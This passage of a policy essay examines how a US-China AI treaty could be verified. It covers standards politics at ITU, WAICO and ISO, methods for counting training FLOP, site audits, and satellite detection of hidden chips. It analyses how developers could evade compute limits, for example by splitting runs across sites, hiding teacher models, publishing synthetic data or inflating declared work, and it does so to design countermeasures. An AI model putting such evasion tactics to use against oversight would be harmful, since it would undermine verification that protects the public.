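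The agent group is supposed to work out how people can recognize an AI agent, keep it within limits and hold it accountable. Constantin (2026), in *UN's digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*, described a focus group as ITU's usual way of gathering experts before any formal standard exists. A focus group's report goes to one of ITU's permanent study groups, which may or may not turn it into a standard. New IP also grew out of the work of a focus group, which a Huawei engineer chaired.

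The two new groups are evidence of where Chinese institutions invest their time, though neither will count FLOP. Stokel-Walker quoted Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs ITU's study group on security and complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is. Taddei advised looking at the Chinese, saying "they have planned it, they have organized themselves." The contrast may reflect American companies' absence as much as Chinese ambition. If only one side sends engineers, its drafts will usually be adopted, whatever its motives.

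### The organization in Shanghai

A week later, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep AI's development beneficial, safe and fair.

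The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam signed on 31 July. Their signatures brought the total to at least 34. The United States has not joined.

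It is unclear whether WAICO will write standards. The foreign ministry's summary of the agreement doesn't mention them, but the RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet countries, lists "harmonizing technical standards" among WAICO's main functions, along with making AI systems work together and supporting open-source software. When Xi Jinping promoted the organization to APEC leaders in November 2025, he said he hoped it would help countries cooperate on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards," according to an account published by Fudan University.

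This last phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because it seems to be stock wording for AI cooperation rather than a description of a planned committee. The Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, used almost the same words in a statement on AI that appears in Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*. "Harmonizing" could also mean encouraging members to adopt ISO standards, which would help a shared counting method rather than compete with it.

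WAICO couldn't host a method for checking both the United States and China unless the United States joined, which seems very unlikely. But many of its members have national bodies that can vote on ISO drafts, and together these bodies could supply a good part of the negative votes needed to defeat a draft of such a method. China has shown no sign so far that it intends to use WAICO this way, and membership of a Chinese-led organization doesn't oblige Brazil to share China's views on utilization.

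### Three explanations and what they predict

One explanation for this activity is that China wants commercial and political advantage. Companies with patents in a standard can charge for licences, and a government that shapes the rules may be able to export its preferences along with its equipment. The attempt to make WAPI compulsory fits this explanation best.

The second explanation is industrial catch-up. China spent decades paying to use other countries' technology, and its planners see standards as part of getting other countries to pay for Chinese technology. This accounts well for the numerical targets, the local subsidies and the promise to convert international standards. It also accounts for the large number of minor proposals, which are poorly suited to seizing control but are to be expected when people are rewarded for submitting them.

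Chinese officials themselves offer a third account, in which they prefer multilateral technical forums because every country has a place there. China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) supports standards work through ISO, IEC and ITU, and the industry minister, Li Lecheng, called for "openness and inclusiveness" at the Geneva summit. A sceptic would reply that China likes forums where governments have votes and is less fond of the IETF, where they don't. That is true, but a preference can be sincere and convenient at once. (The American fondness for forums led by private companies is convenient too.)

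| If China mainly wants | Its delegates would probably | It would be surprising if they |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial or political advantage | Push for rules that suit Chinese chips, and try another body after a defeat | Accepted a correction that raised the totals of Chinese developers |
| Industrial catch-up | Submit many drafts, seek editorships, and adopt the finished method at home | Blocked a sound method because an American had written it |
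| Multilateral technical forums | Ask for wide membership and equal status for both countries' methods | Rejected a fair result from a committee they had chosen |

These predictions overlap, so one dispute may reveal little about which explanation is right. For example, the run of 100,000 chips for 30 days would perform about 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP at full speed. If a draft method assumes 40 percent utilization whenever records are missing, but a cluster of Chinese chips really reaches 30 percent, the method would give 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the limit, for a run that used about 0.78 × 10^26. Chinese engineers would rightly object under all three explanations.

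The reverse case is more informative. Suppose the draft assumes 35 percent and tests show that a newer Chinese cluster reaches 45. The method would then report 0.91 × 10^26 FLOP for a run that really used 1.17 × 10^26. If Chinese engineers supported a higher figure, it would be fairly strong evidence that they wanted an accurate method. (The committee should try the same experiment on the Americans.)

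If China were reluctant to have its chips counted, its motive would be harder to interpret. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a complete list of the chips in Chinese data centres might show that some had arrived in breach of American rules. China would then have a reason to resist an inventory even if it complied fully with the AI agreement. The two governments could limit what the verifier may do with the list, but a standards committee can't guarantee that the US government won't prosecute anyone.

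China's conduct in other inspection systems gives some reason for optimism. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail within countries, points to civil nuclear power, where the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects facilities in China alongside two Chinese agencies. Both agencies sit within ministries that the Communist Party leads, but the essay suggests that competence and transparency can partly make up for their lack of independence. The comparison is seriously limited, however, because China, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, chose which civilian facilities to offer for inspection. An AI verifier would need access to facilities that China might prefer not to offer.

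Catching up probably explains most of the volume of Chinese standards work, and the search for advantage explains several of the famous disputes. This is moderately encouraging for a drafting group, because most Chinese engineers at SC 42 would have ordinary professional reasons to want a method that works and carries their names. Trouble would start if officials in Beijing decided that the method was a tool for holding China back. When the head of Anthropic, an American AI company, published an essay in September 2026 calling for a slowdown that would keep the restrictions on chip sales, a Chinese state newspaper called it a "Cold War playbook" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). Chinese state media might criticize a counting method with only American authors in the same way.

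### Research that both sides can trust

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026, is a small test of joint drafting. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying and Wang Dong, who are Chinese scholars of international affairs, and Jeffrey Ding, an American scholar of Chinese technology. Shih and colleagues treat oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary.

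For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, oversight might involve inspectors visiting a developer, reading its records and interviewing its staff. In a proof-based check, the developer might supply evidence that a computer can confirm, such as a mathematical proof that its compute total is correct, without revealing its code or data. An infrastructure-based check might rely on the chips, the network between them or the power supply.

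Standards bodies would have a different job in each case. Inspectors need common record formats and a way to calculate the total from those records, and SC 42 could start work on both now. Proofs need an exact statement of what the developer is proving. Even a flawless proof that a run used less than 10^26 FLOP doesn't help if the two countries disagree about whether abandoned attempts count. Checks on infrastructure need equipment that both countries trust, and a published specification doesn't show that a particular device meets it.

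The approaches also require different kinds of trust. A Chinese laboratory might tolerate a short visit from foreign inspectors but refuse a permanent American device on its network. An American developer might rather install a device that reports one number than host Chinese engineers who understand everything they see. Using more than one approach gives negotiators something to trade, and it makes cheating harder because a developer has to keep several false stories consistent.

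Shih and colleagues also consider how to advance "mutually trusted R&D," meaning research on verification that both countries can rely on. Such research matters because the side that designs a tool learns its weaknesses first. Publishing the design of a network tap helps, but it isn't enough if only one side has the equipment or money to test it.

A practical arrangement would have each country's engineers attack the other's prototype before anyone proposes it as a standard. They could separately build the same tool from a common design and compare the results on a training run of known size. Harmless workloads and older chips would be enough for the first attempts and would raise fewer export control problems. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding acceptable arrangements will take more research and testing, and contact with governments and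 industry. A standards committee would be a poor place to begin this work, but it could use the results later.

### What the United States wants from ITU

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) argued that many international bodies, including the ITU, had proposed burdensome AI rules or come under the influence of Chinese companies. But it also told American officials to use their position in those bodies to promote innovation and counter authoritarian influence, which requires them to participate.

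At the same time, the US administration rejects much of what the standards bodies might do. "We totally reject global governance of AI," the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi in February 2026, as Common Dreams reported. The United States also voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, though two Americans and two Chinese experts serve on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'*.

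ITU's mandate on AI used to have strong American support. Resolution 214, which member states adopted in 2022, drew on a joint proposal from the United States and Canada as well as a European one. Two years later, Australia, Canada and the United States proposed another resolution, on AI standards for telecommunications, in *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024).

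By 2026 the American position had changed. ITU's member states met in Doha from 9 to 27 November for their plenipotentiary conference, which elects the organization's leaders and sets its work every four years. Before the meeting, the United States proposed rewriting Resolution 214. According to CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, the new text would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence," removed references to shared concerns, and prohibited ITU work supporting AI governance, regulation and ethics. The article describes the other five proposals on the resolution, including a joint one from China, India and Viet Nam, as modest.

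*Why the next UN tech election matters*, from CEPA, an American think tank that follows European security, had warned against this approach. It argued that "a vote of one does not win at the ITU" and that the United States would be left out of the conversation if it reflexively rejected certain phrases.

The United States still did well in the elections. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American secretary-general, ran unopposed and received 164 of 173 votes, as Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed* reported. The United States and China both won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board, while Russia won no seat on either. Alexander saw the results as a sign that open battles between democracies and authoritarian states over the internet were fading, though Bogdan-Martin's win is weak evidence of that because she had no opponent.

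The outcome on AI is harder to judge because ITU restricted the provisional text to authorized users, so the public couldn't see at the close of the conference whether any of the American wording had survived. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the conference made AI standards for security and interoperability one of its priorities, and that 158 of the 179 member states attending signed its Final Acts. ITU announced in a headline in its *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026) that governments had reached consensus on AI.

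Some members of Congress worry more about American absence than about ITU's mandate. China will host the next world conference on radio frequencies in Shanghai in 2027. In July 2026, 19 lawmakers from both parties asked the administration for its strategy (IANS, *US lawmakers sound alarm over China's Wi-Fi push*, 2026). In October, two senators were still urging the administration to name a leader for the American delegation (IANS, *US senators warn of China threat to 6G*, 2026).

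If the proposed prohibition became ITU policy, it would probably rule out work on a method for checking an AI agreement, because such work is hard to describe as anything but support for governance. Even if the work went ahead, the United States could block approval of the method at the end. An American negotiator who wanted ITU as the host would therefore first have to change American policy. SC 42 avoids that problem for now because ANSI, a private organization, casts the American vote there. It would still help if the US government confirmed that "super intelligence" means the same thing as the "artificial intelligence" in SC 42's title.

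## Writing a method for counting computing power

The European Union already has a legal threshold for computing power and rules for calculating whether a model exceeds it. A working group on counting FLOP could use those rules as a decent first draft for a treaty method. But the rules rely on developers to estimate their own totals in good faith, and countries that need a verifier are unlikely to trust each other that much.

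### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer's duties then include notifying the European Commission, testing the model and reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

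President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same threshold.

These thresholds are less exact than they look. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the European one assumes, among other things, that somebody can measure training computation reliably. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), the American order did not specify whether fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, counted toward the total. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no threshold that attaches a duty to inference, the computation a model performs when people use it.

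The verifier of an AI agreement needs to settle the hard cases in a counting method before arriving at a foreign data centre. A domestic regulator can leave some of the method vague, because it can order a company to hand over its records and settle those cases later.

### Two estimates of the same run

One way to estimate a run's computation is from the size of the model. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters (roughly, its weights) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backward to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

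total = 6 × parameters × tokens.

A model with 4 × 10^11 parameters that trains on 1.5 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The other way is to multiply the number of chips by each chip's maximum rate, the utilization and the training time. Suppose the developer trained this model on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Each chip has a maximum rate of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. At 30 percent utilization, the total is about 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP.

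The two results match so well partly because 30 percent is a convenient choice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's research centre, gives 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for language models. Across that range, the same chips would perform between 2.5 × 10^25 and 7.4 × 10^25 FLOP over the same 90 days.

The formula based on model size is more accurate when its inputs are known. It leaves out the work of relating each token to all the others, which grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, so Erben and colleagues consider the formula good enough in most cases. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only those parameters. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, estimates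 from the two methods can differ by a factor of two.

Measuring utilization helps only if everyone defines it the same way. *Thomson* (2026) describes a developer that applied the Commission's version of the hardware formula. Using the utilization measured for each stage of training, the developer estimated 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP for its larger model, about 2.2 times the estimate with an assumed utilization of 30 percent. One stage had a utilization of 85 percent, which is far above the usual range. The developer may have measured how often software reported the chips as busy, which can include time spent waiting for data, rather than how much arithmetic they did.

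Developers will probably prefer the hardware method because the other formula requires them to disclose the model's size and the amount of training data, which companies guard closely. Erben and colleagues also favour the hardware method for regulation, but suggest that developers report both results, since it is harder to falsify two sets of records consistently. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That tolerance is far too generous for a treaty, because a developer could report 9 × 10^25 FLOP by one method and 8 × 10^26 by the other without being flagged.

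### One chip, several maximum rates

Even a chip's maximum rate depends on the kind of calculation. The H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit ones. It can also double its nominal rate by skipping numbers that the developer has set to zero in a fixed pattern (*sparsity*). The table shows how the count for the example run changes if the verifier keeps the 30 percent utilization but picks a different rate.

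| Rate the verifier uses | FLOP per second | Estimated total for the run |
|---|---:|---:|
| 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | 3.7 × 10^25 |
| 16-bit with sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10^15 | 7.4 × 10^25 |
| 8-bit with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^26 |

A verifier who uses the wrong line of a data sheet could calculate that a run went well over the limit when it used little more than a third of the computing power allowed. The standard must therefore require developers to record which format they used at each stage. If a chip handled several formats at once and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest format, which errs toward overcounting.

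The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. This seems reasonable, because models trained with the same number of 32-bit or 16-bit operations perform almost equally well. But researchers have also built models that replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues estimate that this could reduce the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, so the example run would count as less than 10^24 FLOP. They derived that figure from energy savings, which are an indirect measure of operations, so it is only a rough guide. A committee would have to decide how much a simple addition should count before somebody trains a powerful model that relies on such operations.

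Whether to count integer operations is an easier question. The American order and the California law cover "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, which are those on decimal numbers. A treaty should count both, or developers will have a reason to train in integers.

The standard also needs a list of chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements, covers only specialized AI chips, leaving out ordinary processors and gaming hardware. That limit is sensible for an inventory, because inspecting every gaming computer would be impractical. But when a developer declares the total computing power used in a run, it should have to include any unlisted chips it used.

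### What counts toward a model

A verifier needs two totals. The model total covers the computation that went into one model and shows whether the run exceeded the limit. The site total covers all the computation done on the site's machines and shows whether the declarations left anything out. Much of this computation belongs only in the site total.

The Commission published guidelines on the model total in 2025. Under these guidelines, developers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's abilities. The table compares the Commission's decisions with the recommendations of Erben and colleagues.

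| Type of computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count | Count |
| Generating training data that stays private | Count, including discarded data | Generally leave out |
| Generating training data that is public | Leave out | Generally leave out |
| Experiments whose results are discarded | Leave out | Leave out |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | Leave out | Leave out |
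| Training several models that become parts of one | Count all of them | Count only the largest |

The difference in the last row could determine whether a developer has broken the rule. If ten models that each took 10^25 FLOP are combined, the result counts as 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's approach and 10^25 under the other. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use their version to hide computation. They had seen no evidence of this, though there was also no treaty to evade at the time.

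**Repeated calculations.** Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later. Repeating all of them adds about two operations per parameter per token, so the chips in the example would perform 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP to do 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP of training. The Commission leaves the repetition out, which makes sense because the model learns nothing from it. But a power meter will measure the energy used for all 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so an accurate declaration has to give both figures. Baker and colleagues list duplicated operations among the problems that compute accounting must handle.

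**Failed runs.** The Commission excludes experiments that contribute only through what people learn from them. By contrast, the first principle in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is to count everything a project uses. The exclusion is easier to defend, because a failed experiment adds nothing directly to the model, but a developer could abuse it by stopping a run at 9 × 10^25 FLOP, resuming a month later and calling the first part a failed run. The Commission's rules count the training behind any weights that end up in the model, but a verifier can't apply that rule without knowing where the weights came from. Each declaration should therefore include digital fingerprints of the weights at the start and end of the run.

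**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text generated by other models. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If a model of the same size generated all 1.5 × 10^13 tokens for the example run, generation would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer kept only one token in ten, generation would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, more than three times as much as the training itself.

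Under the Commission's rules, the whole 1.2 × 10^26 counts if the data stay private, and none of it counts if they are publicly available. Public data are exempt because nobody may be able to distinguish synthetic data from other public text. A developer could therefore get under the limit by publishing the data. Most companies would be reluctant to do this because it would also help competitors, but a government that wanted to help several of its own companies might accept that.

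In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that work. The attempts can take far more computation than the learning. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself the board game Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it. A method that counted only changes to the weights would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. Erben and colleagues would count the attempts, and the Commission's general rule apparently would too.

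It is easy to agree that fine-tuning should count toward a model's total computation, partly because it often adds so little. When the Allen Institute for AI adapted Llama 3.1 405B to people's preferences, one stage took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original training. The model's average test score still rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Large reinforcement learning runs can add much more, and another company may carry them out, so the record of past computation has to be passed on with the weights.

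For a treaty, the teacher model's training is probably the most dangerous thing to leave out of the count. A developer could secretly train a teacher with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, have a smaller model imitate it, and declare only the smaller one. The declared total would be accurate, yet the developer could openly sell much of the forbidden model's ability. Requiring developers to count the teacher's training would close this gap in the rules, but a developer willing to hide the teacher will not report it. The site total is the better protection, because the teacher has to run at some site and would add to that site's total.

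Committees could argue about such cases for years. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) define which company activities make AI more capable, not how to total a training run, but their approach is useful here. They would rather count something harmless than miss something important, and they don't worry much about activities that use little computation. For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, a committee could reasonably ignore any item below 10^24, as long as the developer can't split one large item into a hundred small ones.

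### Auditing a whole site

Suppose a verifier checks a data centre with 50,000 H100s over 90 days. At full speed, the chips would perform 3.85 × 10^26 FLOP. The verifier estimates that average utilization was 35 percent, give or take 5 percentage points, so the site total is 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, give or take 1.9 × 10^25. The verifier then subtracts the declared work and looks at what is left.

An undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP would be only about half the size of the error, and one of 10^26 would be five times the error. If the 5 points are one standard deviation and the verifier accepts a 5 percent chance of accusing an honest site, it should raise the alarm when more than 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP are unexplained.

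| Hidden run | Chance of an alarm |
|---:|---:|
| None | 5% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13% |
| 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 95% |
| 10^26 FLOP | More than 99.9% |

This assumes that the verifier knows exactly how much computation the declared work took. A cheating site would try to inflate that figure, perhaps by claiming that a customer service model is very inefficient. To hide 10^26 FLOP, the site would have to make 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP of real declared work look almost four times as large. To hide 10^25 FLOP, it would need to exaggerate by only 8 percent. Re-running samples of the declared work on trusted machines should expose the larger exaggeration but might well miss the smaller one.

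The developer could also spread a run of 10^26 FLOP evenly over ten such sites, hiding 10^25 at each. If the errors in the ten results were independent, adding the results together would help because the errors would partly cancel. The combined error would be about 6 × 10^25, and the verifier would have roughly even odds of noticing the run. But if the method underestimated utilization by 5 percentage points at every site, the errors would total 1.9 × 10^26 and could hide the whole run. So the standard should require laboratories to report random errors separately from errors that every measurement shares.

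### What a power meter can contribute

The verifier could base the 35 percent estimate on readings from the power meters that Baker and colleagues propose. A site with 50,000 H100s would draw roughly 50 megawatts, and electricity companies already measure such loads very accurately.

Estimating FLOP from electricity use is much less accurate. Chips also use power while moving data and waiting for each other, so two jobs that use the same amount of electricity can do different amounts of arithmetic. A laboratory could calibrate the conversion by running known jobs on the same type of machine at, say, 20, 30 and 40 percent utilization and recording the power each time. The standard would have to specify those jobs, how often to repeat the calibration, and what to do when the site installs new cooling equipment.

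The verifier also has to compare the result with the utilization that each declared job *should* reach. If a job could reach 45 percent utilization and the developer claims 25, the 20-point gap might come from bad engineering or an undeclared job. Baker and colleagues note that the sensors could be installed in existing data centres, whereas some chip-based methods would need new hardware.

Counting chip-hours avoids some of these difficulties. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job, convert the hours on different chips to a common unit, publish the breakdown every two weeks and have an outside auditor check it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes reporting how companies divide their computing, and gives a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. Such logs could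 supply much of what a treaty declaration needs.

The 50,000 chips provide 108 million chip-hours over 90 days. At 35 percent utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 80 million of them, which would be hard to overlook. A run of 10^25 would take 8 million, or about 7 percent. Dean and Larsen's example of a company report also lists 7 percent of computing as idle, for spare machines, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use. They argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. That is much lower than the 14 percent in the site audit above, but it could still hide most of a 10^25 run.

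### The precedent in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have been doing similar subtraction for decades. The operator of a plant measures the uranium or plutonium in each area at regular intervals, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the books and takes its own measurements. The balance equation is:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

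If a store starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200, ships 150 and has 548 at the end, 2 kilograms are unaccounted for. They weren't necessarily stolen, because material sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, and every measurement has some error. Inspectors have to judge whether the difference is larger than such errors can explain.

An AI agreement could copy the way standards bodies and the IAEA divide measurement work. ISO publishes laboratory methods, such as ISO 7097 for uranium and ISO 12183 for plutonium. The IAEA publishes *International Target Values*, the uncertainties a competent laboratory should achieve with each type of measurement under normal conditions. For the best chemical methods, these are around 0.1 percent. The IAEA also has expected uncertainties for the material balance of a whole plant, including 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment and 1 percent for plutonium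 reprocessing. For AI, SC 42 could write the method for estimating utilization, and the verification agency could publish the accuracy it expects from chip records, power meters and other evidence. The agency could tighten its targets as laboratories improved, without another ballot.

Even good measurements can leave enough plutonium unaccounted for to make a bomb. A large reprocessing plant might handle 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a 1 percent error is 80 kilograms. The IAEA considers 8 kilograms enough that a bomb can't be ruled out. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its reprocessing plant at Tokai had accumulated a shortfall of 206 kilograms over about 25 years, and later cut the figure to 59 kilograms after better estimates of losses such as plutonium in waste. Because of such uncertainties, the IAEA supplements its accounting with cameras, seals and frequent inspections.

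| | Large plutonium plant | The AI site above |
|---|---:|---:|
| Amount handled | 8,000 kg a year | 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days |
| Relative uncertainty | 1% | 14% |
| Absolute uncertainty | 80 kg | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Amount that matters | 8 kg | 10^26 FLOP |
| Uncertainty compared with that amount | 10 times as large | One-fifth as large |

The AI verifier measures far less accurately but has an easier job, because a forbidden run would use most of the site's computing power. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the uncertainty would be twice the amount the verifier needs to detect, which is closer to the problem at the plutonium plant.

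Computing also has no opening or closing stock, since nobody can save unused chip-hours from one month to the next. This removes two terms from the equation, but it also means verifiers cannot measure the computing again later. An inspector who doubts a plutonium balance can reweigh the material in the store, whereas a finished computation leaves only model weights, logs and whatever the sensors recorded. Verifiers therefore need to install their instruments, or arrange for chips to sign reports of their activity, before the run starts.

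### What existing standards measure

No existing international standard provides a complete method for either total. ISO/IEC 30134-5 defines a measure of how busy a data centre's servers are, but it wasn't designed to count the arithmetic in AI training. ITU's Recommendation F.748.11, from 2020, covers benchmarks for processors that run neural networks, and China's national standard GB/T 45087 sets out performance tests for AI servers. These documents would help a committee compare chips and choose test conditions, but not decide whether a failed run counts.

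Industry has come closer to writing a method for counting computing power. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published advice on measuring training computation in 2024, and Erben and colleagues agree with much of it. MLPerf, a set of benchmarks from an industry consortium, records how long different machines take to train the same model to the same quality. These results could show whether a developer's claimed utilization is plausible. However, companies submit them to show how fast their machines are, while a developer trying to stay under a limit would have reason to understate its machines' speed.

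The Commission's guidelines come closest to a complete method, but their tolerance is too wide for a treaty. Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. A developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^25 FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10^26. The wide margin is reasonable because developers often have to estimate the total before training ends. A treaty method could allow this margin for the first declaration and then require a corrected total, with a much smaller margin, a few weeks after the run.

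A joint American and Chinese draft could reasonably start with the Commission's list of what to count, and add a fixed definition of utilization, records of where weights came from, and a separate site total. It should also drop developers' freedom to choose the method.

### The chips nobody can trace

All of this works only at sites the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten used data from Epoch AI, a research group, to estimate how many chips might be at sites it doesn't know about. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Much of the remaining 4.5 million should be traceable with more effort, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

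That is a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, not evidence that one exists. But a million H100-speed chips running at 35 percent utilization could perform 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, enough for 27 runs at the limit. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI had located data centres housing only about 15 percent of the total, though it was looking only for large ones.

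Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, an automatic classifier found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts (enough to power about 10,000 H100s) and missed all four smaller ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's assessment of what is visible with the time each site would need at 35 percent utilization.

| H100s or equivalent | Appearance from outside | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
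|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | Very large, and difficult to conceal | 3 days | 33 days |
| 10,000 | Unusually large cooling plant for the building | 33 days | 11 months |
| 1,000 | Similar cooling to a hospital or hotel | 11 months | 9 years |
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 9 years | 92 years |

A limit of 10^26 FLOP suits satellite monitoring fairly well, because a site small enough to escape notice would need most of a year or more to reach it. A limit of 10^25 FLOP is a poor fit, since a site of 5,000 chips could reach it in about ten weeks. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their boundary of 10,000 chips also rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may well do better.

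New chips are easier to control, because TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones and only three companies make the fast memory they need. If verifiers tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to search only for chips sold before the agreement, though there will be more of those each year the agreement is delayed.

### If powerful models need less computing

The most serious objection to a 10^26 limit comes from one of the companies it would cover. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and has the company's figures. Even a perfectly enforced treaty with a 10^26 limit would not have required tests of most of these models that year.

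Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and similarly warned that a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 since June. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which makes the recommendation somewhat more credible.

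backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing power. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more than 10^26, and that the important number is how much computation the *dangerous* abilities require. Both points are fair. Nesov had also guessed that one family of Claude models took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format, and now suspected fewer operations in 16-bit. When a careful outsider can be wrong by that much, it is a good argument for declarations and a common way of counting.

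The trend is harder to answer than the 2026 figures. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need about 10^25 in two years. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some of these improvements work best in large runs. Davidson uses invented numbers to describe a technique that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A small secret site might therefore gain less from new algorithms than a large company does, but it would still gain something.

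Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues want the EU's threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so they expect it to rise as companies spend more on training. An agreement meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of reach needs a threshold that falls. Four of the eight proposals for international control that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed give a numerical threshold, and their bans begin at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP. Governments could also add a trigger based on what a model can do, so that the rules cover small but dangerous models.

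The counting method still works, because the same procedure can measure a run of 10^25 FLOP or 10^26. But it has to become more accurate as the threshold falls. To have a 95 percent chance of noticing a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP at the site with 50,000 chips, the verifier would need to know average utilization to within about 0.8 percentage points instead of 5.

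## Writing a protocol for testing models

A rule of "no training run above 10^26 FLOP without prior testing" requires a method for testing models as well as one for counting FLOP, and the test matters more if developers can build dangerous models with less computing power. An evaluation protocol is the written procedure for such a test, covering the tasks, the testers' access to the model, the scoring and the report. It is harder to write than a method for counting FLOP, because two competent laboratories can give the same model the same tasks and get very different scores without either making a mistake.

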